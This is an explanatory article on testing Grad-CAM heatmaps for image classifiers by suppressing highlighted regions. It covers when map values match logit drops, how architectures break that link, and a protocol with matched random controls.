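# Suppressing Grad-CAM Regions as a Baseline Test of What an Image Classifier Uses

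## Heatmaps, suppression and what it means for a region to be used

An image classifier takes in a picture and returns a label from a fixed list, such as "blue jay" or "tractor". Modern classifiers are neural networks. Their behaviour comes from millions of learned numbers rather than written rules, so reading the code doesn't explain why a photo got its label. Grad-CAM (Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping) is one of the most widely used tools for investigating this. It produces a heatmap to lay over the photo, bright where the image counts towards the label. A bright patch may show a part of the picture that the network used, but the heatmap alone doesn't establish this. An easy test is to remove the patch, run the network again, and see whether the answer changes more than it does when another patch of the same size is removed.

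### From pixels to a label

Most of these classifiers are convolutional neural networks. Each layer of such a network slides small learned filters across its input. Each filter responds to some pattern, perhaps an edge in the early layers and something closer to an object part in the later ones. Its responses at every position form a grid called a channel, and the stack of channels is the layer's feature map. For example, *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) describes a network that sorts photos into 70 aircraft families. Its last feature map has 768 channels on a 7 × 7 grid, so it represents each photo as 49 cells of 768 numbers, and each cell corresponds roughly to one patch of the image.

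In the simplest design, the network then averages each channel over all the cells, and a final layer takes a weighted sum of those averages for every class. The result is the class's logit, its raw score:

$$y^c = \sum_k w_k^c \, \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}^k$$

Here $A_{ij}^k$ is the value of channel $k$ at row $i$ and column $j$, $Z$ is the number of cells, and $w_k^c$ is the learned weight of channel $k$ for class $c$. The logit usually also includes a constant term. The network predicts the class with the highest logit. To get probabilities, it raises $e$ to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum, so that the probabilities sum to one.

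A class's probability depends on every logit, so when an experiment alters the image, the probability of "blue jay" can fall because another bird's logit rose, even if the blue jay logit didn't change. Sharma records both the logit and the probability, along with the margin, which is the true class's logit minus the highest other logit.

### How Grad-CAM makes its map

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, wanted a heatmap that would work on any convolutional network without retraining it. The user picks a class $c$ and a layer, normally the last convolutional one, and runs the image through the network. A backward pass then gives the gradient of the logit with respect to every cell of the feature map, meaning the rate at which the logit would rise if that cell's value went up very slightly. Averaging these gradients over the grid gives one weight per channel:

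$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}$$

The map is the weighted sum of the channels, with negative values set to zero (the operation called ReLU):

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

Suppose one channel responds to blue feathers and has weight 0.5, and another responds to open water and has weight −0.2. A cell over a bird's wing, where the two channels have values 4 and 1, gets 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.8. A cell over a pond, with values 0 and 3, gets −0.6, which Grad-CAM sets to zero. Selvaraju and colleagues remove negative values because those cells probably belong to other categories in the picture, and they found that without this step, maps sometimes highlight more than the class of interest.

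The last step enlarges the small grid to the size of the photo by interpolating between cells. This makes Grad-CAM heatmaps look like soft blobs, since one cell of a 7 × 7 map becomes 32 pixels wide on a photo 224 pixels wide.

Grad-CAM computes its heatmap from one forward pass and part of a backward pass, without changing the image. The gradients describe the effect of tiny changes to the feature map's current values, and removing a wing from the image is a larger change than that. Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, a review of 57 methods papers, that gradients measure local sensitivity, which is not necessarily the same as causal contribution. A cell's value on the heatmap determines how far the logit falls when that cell is removed, but only in certain architectures.

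Selvaraju and colleagues, who introduced Grad-CAM, tested it by covering patches of the input one at a time, measuring the change in the network's score, and checking whether Grad-CAM gave high values to the patches that changed the score most. The rank correlation, averaged over 2,510 images, was 0.254. Three rival methods scored lower, between 0.168 and 0.220, but 0.254 is still a weak correlation, so the heatmap is a poor substitute for covering patches and measuring the effect.

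### Region suppression as a baseline

Region suppression means removing the information in a chosen area, either by changing its pixels or by setting its cells in a feature map to zero. Whatever replaces the pixels is the fill: black, a blur, the mean colour, or content from an image generator. The experimenter computes the Grad-CAM map, picks out the brightest region, suppresses it, and runs the network again. The main measurement is the logit drop,

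$$\Delta = y^c(x) - y^c(x'),$$

where $x$ is the original image and $x'$ the altered one. Over a set of images there is also the flip rate, the share whose predicted class changes.

A drop in the score is weak evidence on its own, because damage anywhere in a photo can cause one. Altered photos also differ from the ones the network learned from, and this distribution shift can change predictions by itself. So the experimenter repeats the suppression on a random region of the same size and shape in the same photo, as a matched random control. If blurring the wing lowers the blue jay logit by 5 points and blurring a random patch lowers it by 1, the 4-point difference is the evidence that the network uses the wing.

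*Explaining AI-Image Detection* (Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues, 2026) treats a heatmap as a claim about causes, which has to survive an intervention. A map passes only if deleting what it highlights moves the classifier's score more than deleting what the best trivial control highlights. The trivial controls are random noise, a blob in the centre of the frame and a map of the image's edges, none of which depends on the classifier. The centred blob can be a surprisingly strong control because the subject of a photo is often in the middle.

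Region suppression is a baseline in the sense of a simple method that a more elaborate one should beat. (Some papers use the word for the replacement pixels.) It needs only a few extra forward passes and no training. A more elaborate method, such as a sparse autoencoder, which is a second network trained to break activations into separate features, ought to reveal something that covering up part of the photo does not. Anyone can blur the region that Grad-CAM highlights and check whether the output changes, so Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) seem too harsh when they write, in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, that Grad-CAM "provides no natural way to experimentally validate the hypothesis" it suggests. A better complaint is that blurring tests less than people usually mean when they say that a model uses a region.

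### Four things "uses" can mean

If a classifier labels a photo "blue jay" and the Grad-CAM map is brightest over the wing, what evidence would show that the model uses the wing?

In the weakest sense, the classifier uses the wing if changing the wing changes the output, even if the predicted class stays the same. Blurring the wing and comparing the logit drop with the matched random control tests this. According to *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), a paper about language models, an intervention supports the claim that editing a part changes the behaviour under the tested conditions. It doesn't show that the part is *the* mechanism, or that the result will hold for other inputs. The same limits apply to the jay result, which concerns only this photo and this kind of blur.

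A stronger reading is that the wing is necessary. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, call a set of pixels necessary if masking it, with all other pixels left visible, changes the predicted class. They also require that no smaller part of the set would do, since otherwise the whole photo would usually qualify. The experiment uses the same blurred photo as before, but now the predicted class has to change. If the blue jay logit falls from 14 to 9 and the runner-up is at 7, the prediction is still blue jay. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) gives the usual intuition behind masking methods, that a part was necessary if removing it significantly affects the prediction. This makes the two readings easy to confuse, because a large drop in the logit can seem to show necessity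 even when the predicted class stays the same.

The classifier may still have used the wing even if covering it doesn't flip the prediction. Suppose the tail has the same blue barring, and either region is enough for the prediction. The prediction then fails only when both are covered, so neither region is necessary on its own. Under the theory of actual causation that Kelly and Chockler draw on, any part of a cause is itself a cause, so the wing still counts as a cause of the output. An experimenter who covers only one region at a time will miss that.

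The sufficiency test reverses the experiment by keeping the wing, masking everything else, and checking whether the network still answers "blue jay". The wing would pass this test but fail the previous one if the tail alone were also enough for that answer. It would do the opposite if the network needed the wing and crest together. Passing can also mean little. In one photo from Kelly and Chockler, a standard network called ResNet50 gave "washbasin" a confidence of 0.6 on the full image, while the sufficient pixels alone still produced "washbasin" but with a confidence of 0.04. In another, the network labelled both the complete photo and a small set of its pixels "ladybug", but adding a handful more pixels to that set changed the answer to "eft", a young newt. So a wing that yields "blue jay" by itself might not do so once the head is visible again. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and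 Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) uses a stricter definition, under which the chosen values must give the same output whatever the rest of the input contains. Testing that would mean pasting the wing into many different pictures rather than onto one blank background.

Often, though, people mean that the classifier used a specific property of the region, such as the *blue* of the wing. A black rectangle can't test this, because it removes colour, outline and feather pattern all at once. Sharma similarly notes that a heatmap highlighting an aircraft's wing doesn't show whether the network has learned a feature for the wing's geometry, its markings or something that tends to appear nearby. The experimenter has to suppress one property and keep the others. Turning the wing grey tests colour. Smoothing the feathers while keeping the edges tests texture, and cutting the wing into tiles and shuffling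 them tests shape.

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) applied this kind of suppression to whole images. A ResNet50 with basic training kept 80% of its original accuracy when they suppressed texture and only 28% when they scrambled local shape. These are dataset averages, so they can't show what the model used in one photo of a jay, but the same operations work inside a highlighted region. Blurring a wing to suppress its texture also removes some of its shape. On a scale where 1 means untouched, Gaussian blur left a shape score of 0.66, compared with 0.80 for a filter that preserves edges.

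The jay example comes from Stevens and colleagues, who tested the colour claim from inside the network. They selected the wing, found an internal feature that responds to blue feathers, and turned it down. The prediction changed to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue plumage. This is only one example, but it gives evidence about the wing's colour specifically, which covering the wing could not do.

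Some properties aren't confined to a region that can be suppressed. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), a user study, notes that heatmaps usually don't highlight general attributes such as colour or image quality, because these don't belong to particular pixels. It adds that the maps may lead people to give such attributes too little weight. In an extreme case, Kuturin and colleagues' detector of AI-generated photos scored 0.9999 out of 1 on held-out images, but 0.7254 once they re-encoded the generated images into the file format of the real ones. Most of the performance had come from compression history, which leaves traces across the entire image.

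### Causes of the output and causes of the label

All four claims concern what happens inside a computer. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) treat the inputs of an algorithm as causes of its output. They stress that this is separate from any causal relation in the outside world, where the thing predicted may cause the features. The jay's wing is blue because the bird is a blue jay, whereas in the network blue pixels help to produce the label "blue jay". Region suppression tests only the causal relation in the network.

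With the jay, the confusion is harmless. With watermarks it isn't. PASCAL VOC is a well-known set of benchmark photos, and according to *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) roughly a fifth of its horse images have a watermark in the lower left corner. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) traces this to the way the organisers gathered the pictures: an automatic crawl of the photo site Flickr, where horse photos very often carried a copyright mark. Nobody noticed for years. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) then describes the decisive experiment. With the mark removed from a horse photo, a classifier no longer recognised the horse. With the mark added to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, it answered "horse". (This was an older kind of classifier and the heatmap wasn't Grad-CAM, but the logic carries over.)

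So the watermark was necessary for the prediction in one photo and enough to create it in another. It clearly caused the output, but it has nothing to do with what makes an animal a horse. *Mark My Words* (2023) discusses a similar case, in which Chinese-character watermarks became tied to the class "carton" in ImageNet, a dataset used to train many vision models. *SwordBench* (2026) creates the fault on purpose by printing the class name in transparent text over training images, then testing with the wrong word, such as "church" across a photo of a tractor.

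*Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation* (2024) states that the effect of an intervention on a model does not, in general, indicate causality in real life. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) similarly distinguishes "why did the system deny me credit" from "why am I not credit-worthy". Region suppression can help answer the first kind of question. If covering a watermark makes the prediction collapse, the test has correctly revealed a problem with the classifier, which relies on the watermark.

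Selvaraju and colleagues found a less obvious example. They trained a network to tell doctors from nurses using 250 images of each from a search engine, and the Grad-CAM maps were bright over faces and hairstyles. In the training images, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they added male nurses and female doctors, keeping the number of images the same, accuracy on test images rose from 82% to 90%. This is decent but indirect evidence that hair and faces had been driving the output. Covering those regions and rerunning the original network, with a matched random control, would have tested this directly.

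## Mathematical results on when a highlighted region affects the output

Whether a cell highlighted by Grad-CAM affects the output depends on the network's head, which is everything between the last feature map and the logit. With one common kind of head, the Grad-CAM map already shows how suppressing a region would change the output, provided that the experimenter zeroes cells of the last feature map rather than changing pixels. With other heads, the brightest cell on the map can have no effect on the output.

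### When the map equals the logit drop

The simplest head is the one described earlier, which averages each channel over the grid (global average pooling) and then takes a weighted sum. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, list three popular families that work this way: ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets. As Selvaraju and colleagues point out, swapping the order of the two sums turns the logit into a sum over locations:

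$$y^c = b^c + \sum_{i,j} s_{ij}^c, \qquad s_{ij}^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_k w_k^c A_{ij}^k$$

Here $b^c$ is the bias and $s_{ij}^c$ is the contribution of one cell. Setting every channel of that cell to zero removes $s_{ij}^c$ and leaves the other terms unchanged, so the logit drops by exactly $s_{ij}^c$.

Grad-CAM gives the same number. The gradient of the logit with respect to channel $k$ is $w_k^c / Z$ in every cell, so averaging over the cells gives the channel a weight of $w_k^c / Z$, and the map's value before the ReLU is $s_{ij}^c$. The bias doesn't appear because its gradient with respect to the channel values is zero. Draelos and Carin don't consider this a loss, since the bias is the same for every photo.

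Take a 2 × 2 feature map with two channels, one for blue feathers (weight 2) and one for open water (weight −1), and a bias of 1. Dividing by the four cells gives channel weights of 0.5 and −0.25. The logit for "blue jay" is 1 + 4 + 1 − 2 + 1 = 5:

| Cell | Feathers | Water | Contribution | Grad-CAM value | Logit after zeroing the cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 8 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Top right | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
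| Bottom left | 0 | 8 | −2 | 0 | 7 |
| Bottom right | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The contributions also add up, so zeroing the whole top row lowers the score by 4 + 1 = 5 points. No matched random control of two cells can lower the score more than zeroing the two brightest cells does. On a network like this, zeroing the highlighted cells tests whether the code is right, but it can't reveal anything about the network that the map didn't already show.

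Two steps in drawing the heatmap lose part of this information. The ReLU gives the bottom left cell a value of 0, although zeroing that cell raises the logit by 2, so a dark cell may be irrelevant or may count against the class. Most software also rescales each map to run from 0 to 1, so the brightest cells in two photos will look equally bright even if one adds 4 to the logit and the other adds 0.4.

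The equality also applies to only one logit, but the prediction depends on all of them. Suppose the runner-up is Clark's nutcracker, with a logit of 3.5, and the top left cell contributes 6 points to it. Zeroing that cell, the brightest on the blue jay's map, lowers the jay's logit from 5 to 1 and the nutcracker's from 3.5 to −2.5, so the jay's lead grows from 1.5 to 3.5.

Subtracting the nutcracker's map from the jay's would have predicted this. Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, proves that Grad-CAM makes such subtractions automatically if the user computes gradients of the class probability instead of the logit. Before the ReLU, the probability map is

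$$E^c_{\text{prob}} = p^c \sum_{k \neq c} p^k \left(E^c - E^k\right),$$

where $p^k$ is the probability of class $k$ and $E^k$ is its logit map. In a photo of a cat and a dog, the logit map for "tiger cat" also lit up the dog, and the probability map didn't. The disadvantage is that the map fades as the network becomes certain, because every other $p^k$ goes to zero. ResNet-18 gave one photo of an axolotl a probability above $1 - 10^{-15}$, and the probability map failed to highlight the animal. Probabilities are also a nonlinear function of the logits, so the values on this map no longer equal the change from zeroing a cell.

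### What breaks the equality

Some networks, including the ConvNeXt family, put a normalisation layer between the pooling and the weighted sum. This layer subtracts the mean of the pooled channels and divides by their standard deviation. Every cell affects the standard deviation, so zeroing one cell rescales what the others contribute.

Doubling every activation leaves the logit of such a network unchanged, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that programmers add to the divisor. By a standard result in calculus, the Grad-CAM values before the ReLU must then sum to zero, so the map's positive and negative values cancel out for every photo.

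The effect is extreme with only two channels, because normalisation turns the larger pooled value into 1 and the smaller into −1. In the jay example, feathers average 3.5 and water 3, so the logit is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. Small changes to the activations don't change the logit, so all the gradients are zero and the map is blank. But zeroing the top left cell lowers the feather average to 1.5, which makes water the larger channel, and the logit falls to −2. The effect should be much smaller in networks with hundreds of channels, since removing one cell in 49 usually changes the divisor only a little. The map is then an approximation, and the experimenter has to check its accuracy.

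A nonlinear head causes a similar problem. VGG-16, an older network that many experiments still use, passes its last feature map through three fully connected layers with ReLUs in between. Selvaraju and colleagues describe their channel weights as a "partial linearization" of whatever follows the feature map. This approximation can fail badly when the experimenter zeroes a whole cell. For example, if a head caps the logit at 5 and two cells contribute 6 and 2, the slope at the cap is zero and the map is blank, but zeroing the first cell lowers the logit from 5 to 2.

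Cai's framework treats each cell, meaning one location with all its channels, as a player in a cooperative game. A cell's Shapley value is the average drop in score when the cell is removed, taken over all possible orders of removing the cells. To first order, this value is the gradient times the activation, summed over channels. This linear approximation leaves out the second-order term, which captures interactions between cells because it involves the Hessian, which describes how the gradients change as the activations change.

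Adding that term made little difference in practice. Cai kept only the highlighted part of each photo and measured how far the network's confidence fell. For ResNet-18 on the 50,000 ImageNet validation photos, the average fall was 18.73% with Grad-CAM and 18.71% with the corrected map. This is an easy case, though, because ResNet-18 has a linear head, and the only curvature came from the score Cai chose, which included the logarithm of the probability. The correction also would not fix the example with the cap, because a flat function has no slope or curvature.

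The equality also fails if the user applies Grad-CAM to an earlier layer, since more convolutions and ReLUs then lie between the map and the logit. Users may still want an earlier layer because its grid is finer and its gradients can vary by location. In *SVD-Fusion CAM*, Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026) note that a channel's gradient is the same everywhere in the layer just before pooling, so any information from differences between locations has to come from earlier layers. But Selvaraju and colleagues found that Grad-CAM maps distinguish classes much less well in shallow layers, and Draelos and Carin knew of no gradient method with a guarantee for an arbitrary layer.

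*Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) offers some evidence on how much the layer matters. The researchers computed several kinds of heatmap for ResNet-18 and deleted the top-ranked pixels step by step. With maps from the final layer, the first deletion step flipped the prediction for most methods. With maps from the input layer, Grad-CAM produced the smallest fall in confidence of any method. They deleted only pixels whose importance they could certify as robust, so the ranking may not carry over to ordinary heatmaps.

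### How averaging can highlight an unused cell

A curved head makes the map inaccurate, but a head can be perfectly linear and still fool Grad-CAM. Some networks skip the pooling and connect each cell to the logit with a weight of its own:

$$y^c = b^c + \sum_k \sum_{i,j} w_{ij}^{k,c} A_{ij}^k$$

The gradient at a cell is now that cell's own weight. Grad-CAM replaces it with the channel's average over the whole grid, so a cell whose own weight is zero can still get a nonzero weight from the other cells.

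One channel on a 2 × 2 grid is enough to show this. The head gives the top left cell a weight of 0 and the other three a weight of 1, so the average is 0.75. With no bias, the logit is 4:

| Cell | Activation | Weight | Grad-CAM value | HiResCAM value | Logit drop when zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Top right | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| Bottom left | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
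| Bottom right | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2 |

The brightest cell on the Grad-CAM map is the only one that doesn't affect the output. The map can also miss cells that do affect it. If the weights are 2 on the left and −2 on the right, they average to zero and the map is blank, but zeroing a left-hand cell with an activation of 4 would lower the score by 8 points.

HiResCAM, the alternative that Draelos and Carin propose, multiplies each gradient by the activation in the same cell before adding anything up:

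$$H_{ij}^c = \sum_k \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}\, A_{ij}^k$$

If a network ends in a single dense layer, the gradients are that layer's weights, so each value in the HiResCAM map is one of the terms that make up the logit. If the network uses global average pooling, the gradients within a channel are all equal, and HiResCAM gives the same map as Grad-CAM. With several dense layers, Draelos and Carin's guarantee doesn't hold for either method.

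To measure the error on real photos, Draelos and Carin had to build networks in which Grad-CAM and HiResCAM differ. They replaced the pooling in a ResNet-34 and a DenseNet-121 with a small convolution and one dense layer, retrained both networks on PASCAL VOC, and computed the distance between each map and the true contributions. On the ResNet variant, the average distance for Grad-CAM ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for airplanes. The distance for HiResCAM was 0, which follows from the algebra. Grad-CAM doesn't have this error when it is applied to the last layer of an ordinary ResNet.

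Grad-CAM's maps were less accurate than HiResCAM's but looked better to people. Draelos and Carin showed crowd workers 250 pairs of maps, and for most classes the workers more often judged the Grad-CAM map to be focused on the object. Grad-CAM's maps also overlapped slightly more with the objects' outlines, 31.8% against 29.1% on the ResNet variant. Averaging tends to spread the highlighted region, so it covers more of the object whether or not the network uses all of it. This spreading was misleading in chest scans, where Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall for two findings in the lungs, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs.

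Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues put a bound on the damage that averaging can do. Write the gradients as a matrix $G$ with a row for each cell and a column for each channel, and let $W$ hold the weights that a heatmap method uses instead. For a small change $\Delta A$ in the activations, the map mispredicts the change in the score by at most

$$\|G - W\| \, \|\Delta A\|.$$

HiResCAM uses $W = G$, so this error is zero. Grad-CAM uses the same weight in every row, which is the best choice only if the dominant spatial pattern in the gradients is flat. On real images, Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues found that the best single spatial pattern captured 30–35% of the gradients' total squared size. A flat pattern can't capture more than the best one, so averaging would have discarded at least 65% of it. In general, the bound holds only for small changes.

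Cai argues that averaging the gradients into a single weight per channel preserves more of the photo's layout, because individual gradients can be noisy or vanish while activations keep the layout more reliably. This may be a good reason to prefer how a Grad-CAM map looks, but it doesn't restore the map's link to the logit drop. An experimenter can find out which map is right about a given cell by zeroing that cell.

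### A network with no access to part of the photo

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, extended the four-cell example to a theorem and then to a working classifier. The theorem covers a small network with one convolutional layer, a pooling step that keeps local maxima, and one linear layer. The filters and weights are random draws from a normal distribution, except for the linear layer's weights for the bottom half of the grid, which are zero. If there are more than 20 filters, the expected Grad-CAM value is positive at every location where the photo isn't black, including locations in the bottom half, which can't affect the output.

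The theorem is weaker than it may sound because the average is positive only as a result of the ReLU. In a random network, the channel weights are as likely to be negative as positive, so the sum at each cell is too, and the ReLU sets the negative sums to zero. Still, the formula for the expected value is the same in the connected and disconnected halves of the grid, so two identical patches, one in each half, get the same expected brightness.

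Taimeskhanov and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis only describes a network before training, so they trained a realistic one. They removed the last pooling step from VGG-16, which left a final feature map of 14 × 14 cells. In the first dense layer, they fixed the weights for the map's bottom nine rows at zero, so the bottom 54 pixel rows of a 224-pixel photo, 24% of the image, could not affect the output. The network's first guess was still right for 66.5% of ImageNet images (top-1 accuracy), compared with 71.5% for the same design without the zeroed weights. They attribute the small loss to ImageNet subjects usually being near the centre.

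They then made two sets of 100 test images. Each image had one animal in the visible part and another of the same class in the blocked part. They made the first set by joining the top of one ImageNet photo to the bottom of another, and the second with an image generator. For each heatmap, they divided the norm of the blocked part (the square root of its summed squared values) by the norm of the whole map. Grad-CAM scored 22.7% on the joined photos and 21.6% on the generated images, while HiResCAM scored 0 on both.

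The 22.7% score is a ratio of norms, not the share of the heat that falls in the blocked area. It corresponds to about 5% of the map's squared values. A uniform map would score 49%, the square root of 24%. Grad-CAM puts less heat in the blocked area than that, though the correct amount is none. EigenCAM, which uses no information about the class, scored 51.7% and 55.8%, roughly what a uniform map would get.

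Ablation-CAM's score of about 21% is more surprising, because that method gets its channel weights from an intervention, zeroing each channel and recording how far the class score falls. But it then applies each weight to the whole channel, including the cells that the head ignores, even though a correct measurement of a channel's effect doesn't show which locations produced it.

Region suppression would expose the error. Blurring, blackening or replacing the bottom 54 rows of these photos leaves every logit unchanged, because no path connects those pixels to the output. Covering a strip of the same size higher up would normally change the logits. But the experimenter has to test the bottom highlight separately. If the mask covers both animals, or covers only the brightest area and that area lies over the upper animal, the logit will fall as expected and the false highlight below will go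 unnoticed.

### Zeroing a cell and blurring a patch

HiResCAM's map is also wrong on this network. It is blank over the bottom 61% of the photo, but only the bottom 24% has no effect on the output. Pixels in the other 37% can change the output even though the map is blank there. The error comes from the overlay step, not the multiplication. Enlarging the grid and laying it over the photo treats each cell as if it depended only on the pixels directly beneath it.

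A cell's receptive field is the part of the photo that can affect its value. Each convolution computes a cell from a neighbourhood of cells in the layer below, so the field grows with each layer. In this version of VGG-16, a cell of the last feature map appears as a 16-pixel square on the heatmap, but its receptive field is 196 pixels wide. The dense layer uses only the top five rows of cells, and the fields of the fifth row reach down to pixel row 170, so the bottom 54 rows of pixels cannot affect the output. Pixels near the middle of a receptive field usually have more influence than those at its edge, so the position of a bright cell is still informative, though not exact.

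Zeroing a cell is therefore different from blurring the patch under it. Zeroing removes everything the cell holds, including information from distant parts of the photo, but leaves what neighbouring cells hold about the same patch. Blurring changes every cell whose receptive field touches the patch. A blurred wing still activates some channels and may activate new ones, so blurring doesn't set the cells to zero.

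In the blue jay example, zeroing the top left cell lowered the logit by 4 points. Suppose that blurring the wing in the photo changes that cell from 8 (feathers) and 0 (water) to 2 and 2. It also lowers the feather values at the top right from 4 to 2 and at the bottom right from 2 to 1. The new contributions are 0.5, 0, −2 and 0.5, so the logit falls from 5 to 0. Only 3.5 points of that drop come from the cell over the wing. If the feather values had stayed fairly high after the blurring, the drop could as easily have been 2.

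So the equality between the map and the logit drop doesn't extend to pixels, even for a ResNet. What does survive is a way of locating the loss. With global average pooling and a linear final layer,

$$y^c(x) - y^c(x') = \sum_{i,j}\left(s_{ij}^c(x) - s_{ij}^c(x')\right).$$

Subtracting the blurred photo's map from the original's, before the ReLU and without rescaling, gives each cell's exact contribution to the drop.

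The right intervention depends on the claim. Zeroing cells tests the head for a fixed feature map. Someone who says that the classifier uses the jay's wing normally means the wing in the photo, and testing that requires changing pixels and running the entire network. Changing pixels also makes the matched random control necessary again, since no theorem guarantees that the highlighted region will affect the output more than a random one. The weak correlation that Selvaraju and colleagues found between Grad-CAM and the effect of covering patches is therefore less surprising, since they covered pixels and their networks, VGG-16 and AlexNet, both have nonlinear heads.

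The size of the cells also limits how small a region is worth testing. *NObSP* (2026), which introduces another heatmap method, reports that every method it compared scored near zero when the test altered individual pixels. It attributes this to the mismatch between single pixels and the coarse grid, and deletes connected patches instead. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues argue on geometric grounds that an object must cover about four cells for the map's peak to fall reliably inside it. In their experiments, adding a finer layer stopped helping at an object size somewhere between 3.3 and 4.5 cells. On a 7 × 7 grid, four cells are about 8% of the photo. A watermark is often smaller than that, so the map may peak beside it, and a tight mask around the peak could miss the watermark and wrongly suggest that the classifier doesn't use it.

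## Experiments that remove the highlighted region

Covering the highlighted part of a photo and rerunning the network takes a few lines of code, and many papers that use Grad-CAM include some version of this test. Researchers differ in how much of the photo they cover, what they measure, and whether they also cover other regions for comparison. Eshghi and colleagues call the evaluation of these heatmaps "fragmented" because papers follow different protocols.

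### The protocol

A fair test has seven steps:

1. Fix the class and the layer. The class is normally the network's original prediction, and the experimenter keeps following it even if the prediction later changes. For a misclassified photo the true class is a second option, and Sharma tracks the probabilities of both.
2. Compute the Grad-CAM map once, on the original photo. Recomputing it after the photo changes would move the region in the middle of the test.
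3. Choose the region by a fixed fraction of the photo, such as the brightest 10%, rather than by a raw threshold on the map's values. Repeat with a few other fractions.
4. Suppress the region and run the network again. Use the same fill throughout, because the choice of fill can change the result.
5. Do the same to other regions of equal size and shape in the same photo: ten or more random ones, and one that the map ranks low.
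6. For each version, record the logit, its margin over the runner-up, the probability, and whether the predicted class has changed (which gives the flip rate).
7. For each photo, subtract the average drop for the random regions from the drop for the highlighted region. Average these differences over all the photos, and resample the photos to get a confidence interval.

*Deep learning prediction of left atrial structure and function from 12-lead electrocardiograms* has a good design for steps 3 and 5, although it uses heart signals rather than images. It zeroed the top 5%, 10%, 20% and 30% of regions ranked by Grad-CAM, and repeated the random removal five times at each level.

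The random regions should match the highlighted region in shape as well as size. Isolated dots with the same total area damage the image differently, which matters a great deal in some of the experiments below. The easiest way to match both is to move the highlighted mask to a random position. Some random positions will overlap the highlighted region, making it harder to show that removing that region has a larger effect than removing a random one, so the experimenter should either forbid overlap or report how much occurred.

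A low-ranked region is an easier control to beat, since it often falls on sky or grass. If removing the highlighted region has a larger effect, that may show only that the map separates the bird from the background. The check is still useful, because if the bottom tenth of the map matters as much as the top tenth, the ranking is wrong. Ranking the cells before the ReLU helps, because the ReLU hides which of the dark cells count against the class.

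### Why the areas must match

Larger masks tend to lower the score more, whatever they cover, so a removal test should be compared with random masks of equal area. In *Grounding Image Composition with Label-Conditioned Visual Evidence*, Dadras, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-50 to label the composition of photographs, with classes such as "diagonal" and "rule of thirds", and asked three experts to mark the parts of each photo that explained its label. Replacing those parts with the photo's mean colour lowered the logit by 2.03 on average, while random masks of equal area lowered it by only 0.38. This is good evidence that the parts the experts chose also affect the network's prediction.

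But replacing the entire photo lowered the logit by 4.08. A mask that covers the whole photo would therefore rank first by size of drop, even though it doesn't identify any particular region. Masks from a segmentation network lowered the logit by 2.80, also more than the experts' masks did, although on average 39% of the network masks' area lay outside what the experts had marked. None of these masks came from Grad-CAM, but the same problem arises with any heatmap.

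Raw thresholds make comparisons unequal because a heatmap with a broad bright area has more pixels above the threshold than one with a sharp peak. *Region-CAM* (2025), which introduces a heatmap meant to outline objects more accurately, masked every pixel above 85% of the map's maximum. The network's accuracy was 57.16% after masking with Region-CAM's maps and 62.53% with Grad-CAM's. The paper cites the lower figure as evidence that its maps are more reliable, but the difference could come from how much of the image each map removed rather than which parts.

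Fixed fractions have a smaller problem. If a map is positive over only 12% of a photo, its "top 20%" includes pixels the map doesn't highlight. Starting with small fractions reduces this problem.

### A worked example

Suppose a network labels a photo "blue jay". To keep the probabilities simple, the network has only one other class, Clark's nutcracker, whose logit stays at 4.0 throughout. All the numbers in this example are invented.

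| Version of the photo | Blue jay logit | Logit drop | Margin | Probability of blue jay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9.0 | – | 5.0 | 99.3% |
| Highlighted region blurred | 5.2 | 3.8 | 1.2 | 76.9% |
| Random region blurred | 7.9 | 1.1 | 3.9 | 98.0% |

The excess drop is 3.8 − 1.1 = 2.7 points. This supports only the narrow claim that, in this photo, blurring the highlighted region lowers the blue jay logit more than blurring the random region does. The classifier still predicts "blue jay", so the region isn't necessary for that prediction. The excess drop also doesn't show whether the region's colour or shape mattered, or whether the region would be enough by itself.

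One random region is too few to support even the narrow claim. Suppose 19 random regions gave an average drop of 1.1, but three of them gave larger drops than the highlighted region's 3.8. The excess would still be 2.7, but the highlighted region would rank only fourth out of twenty. Ranking first would be stronger evidence, since a region placed at random would do that one time in twenty. Getting stronger evidence than that requires more random regions or, preferably, more photos.

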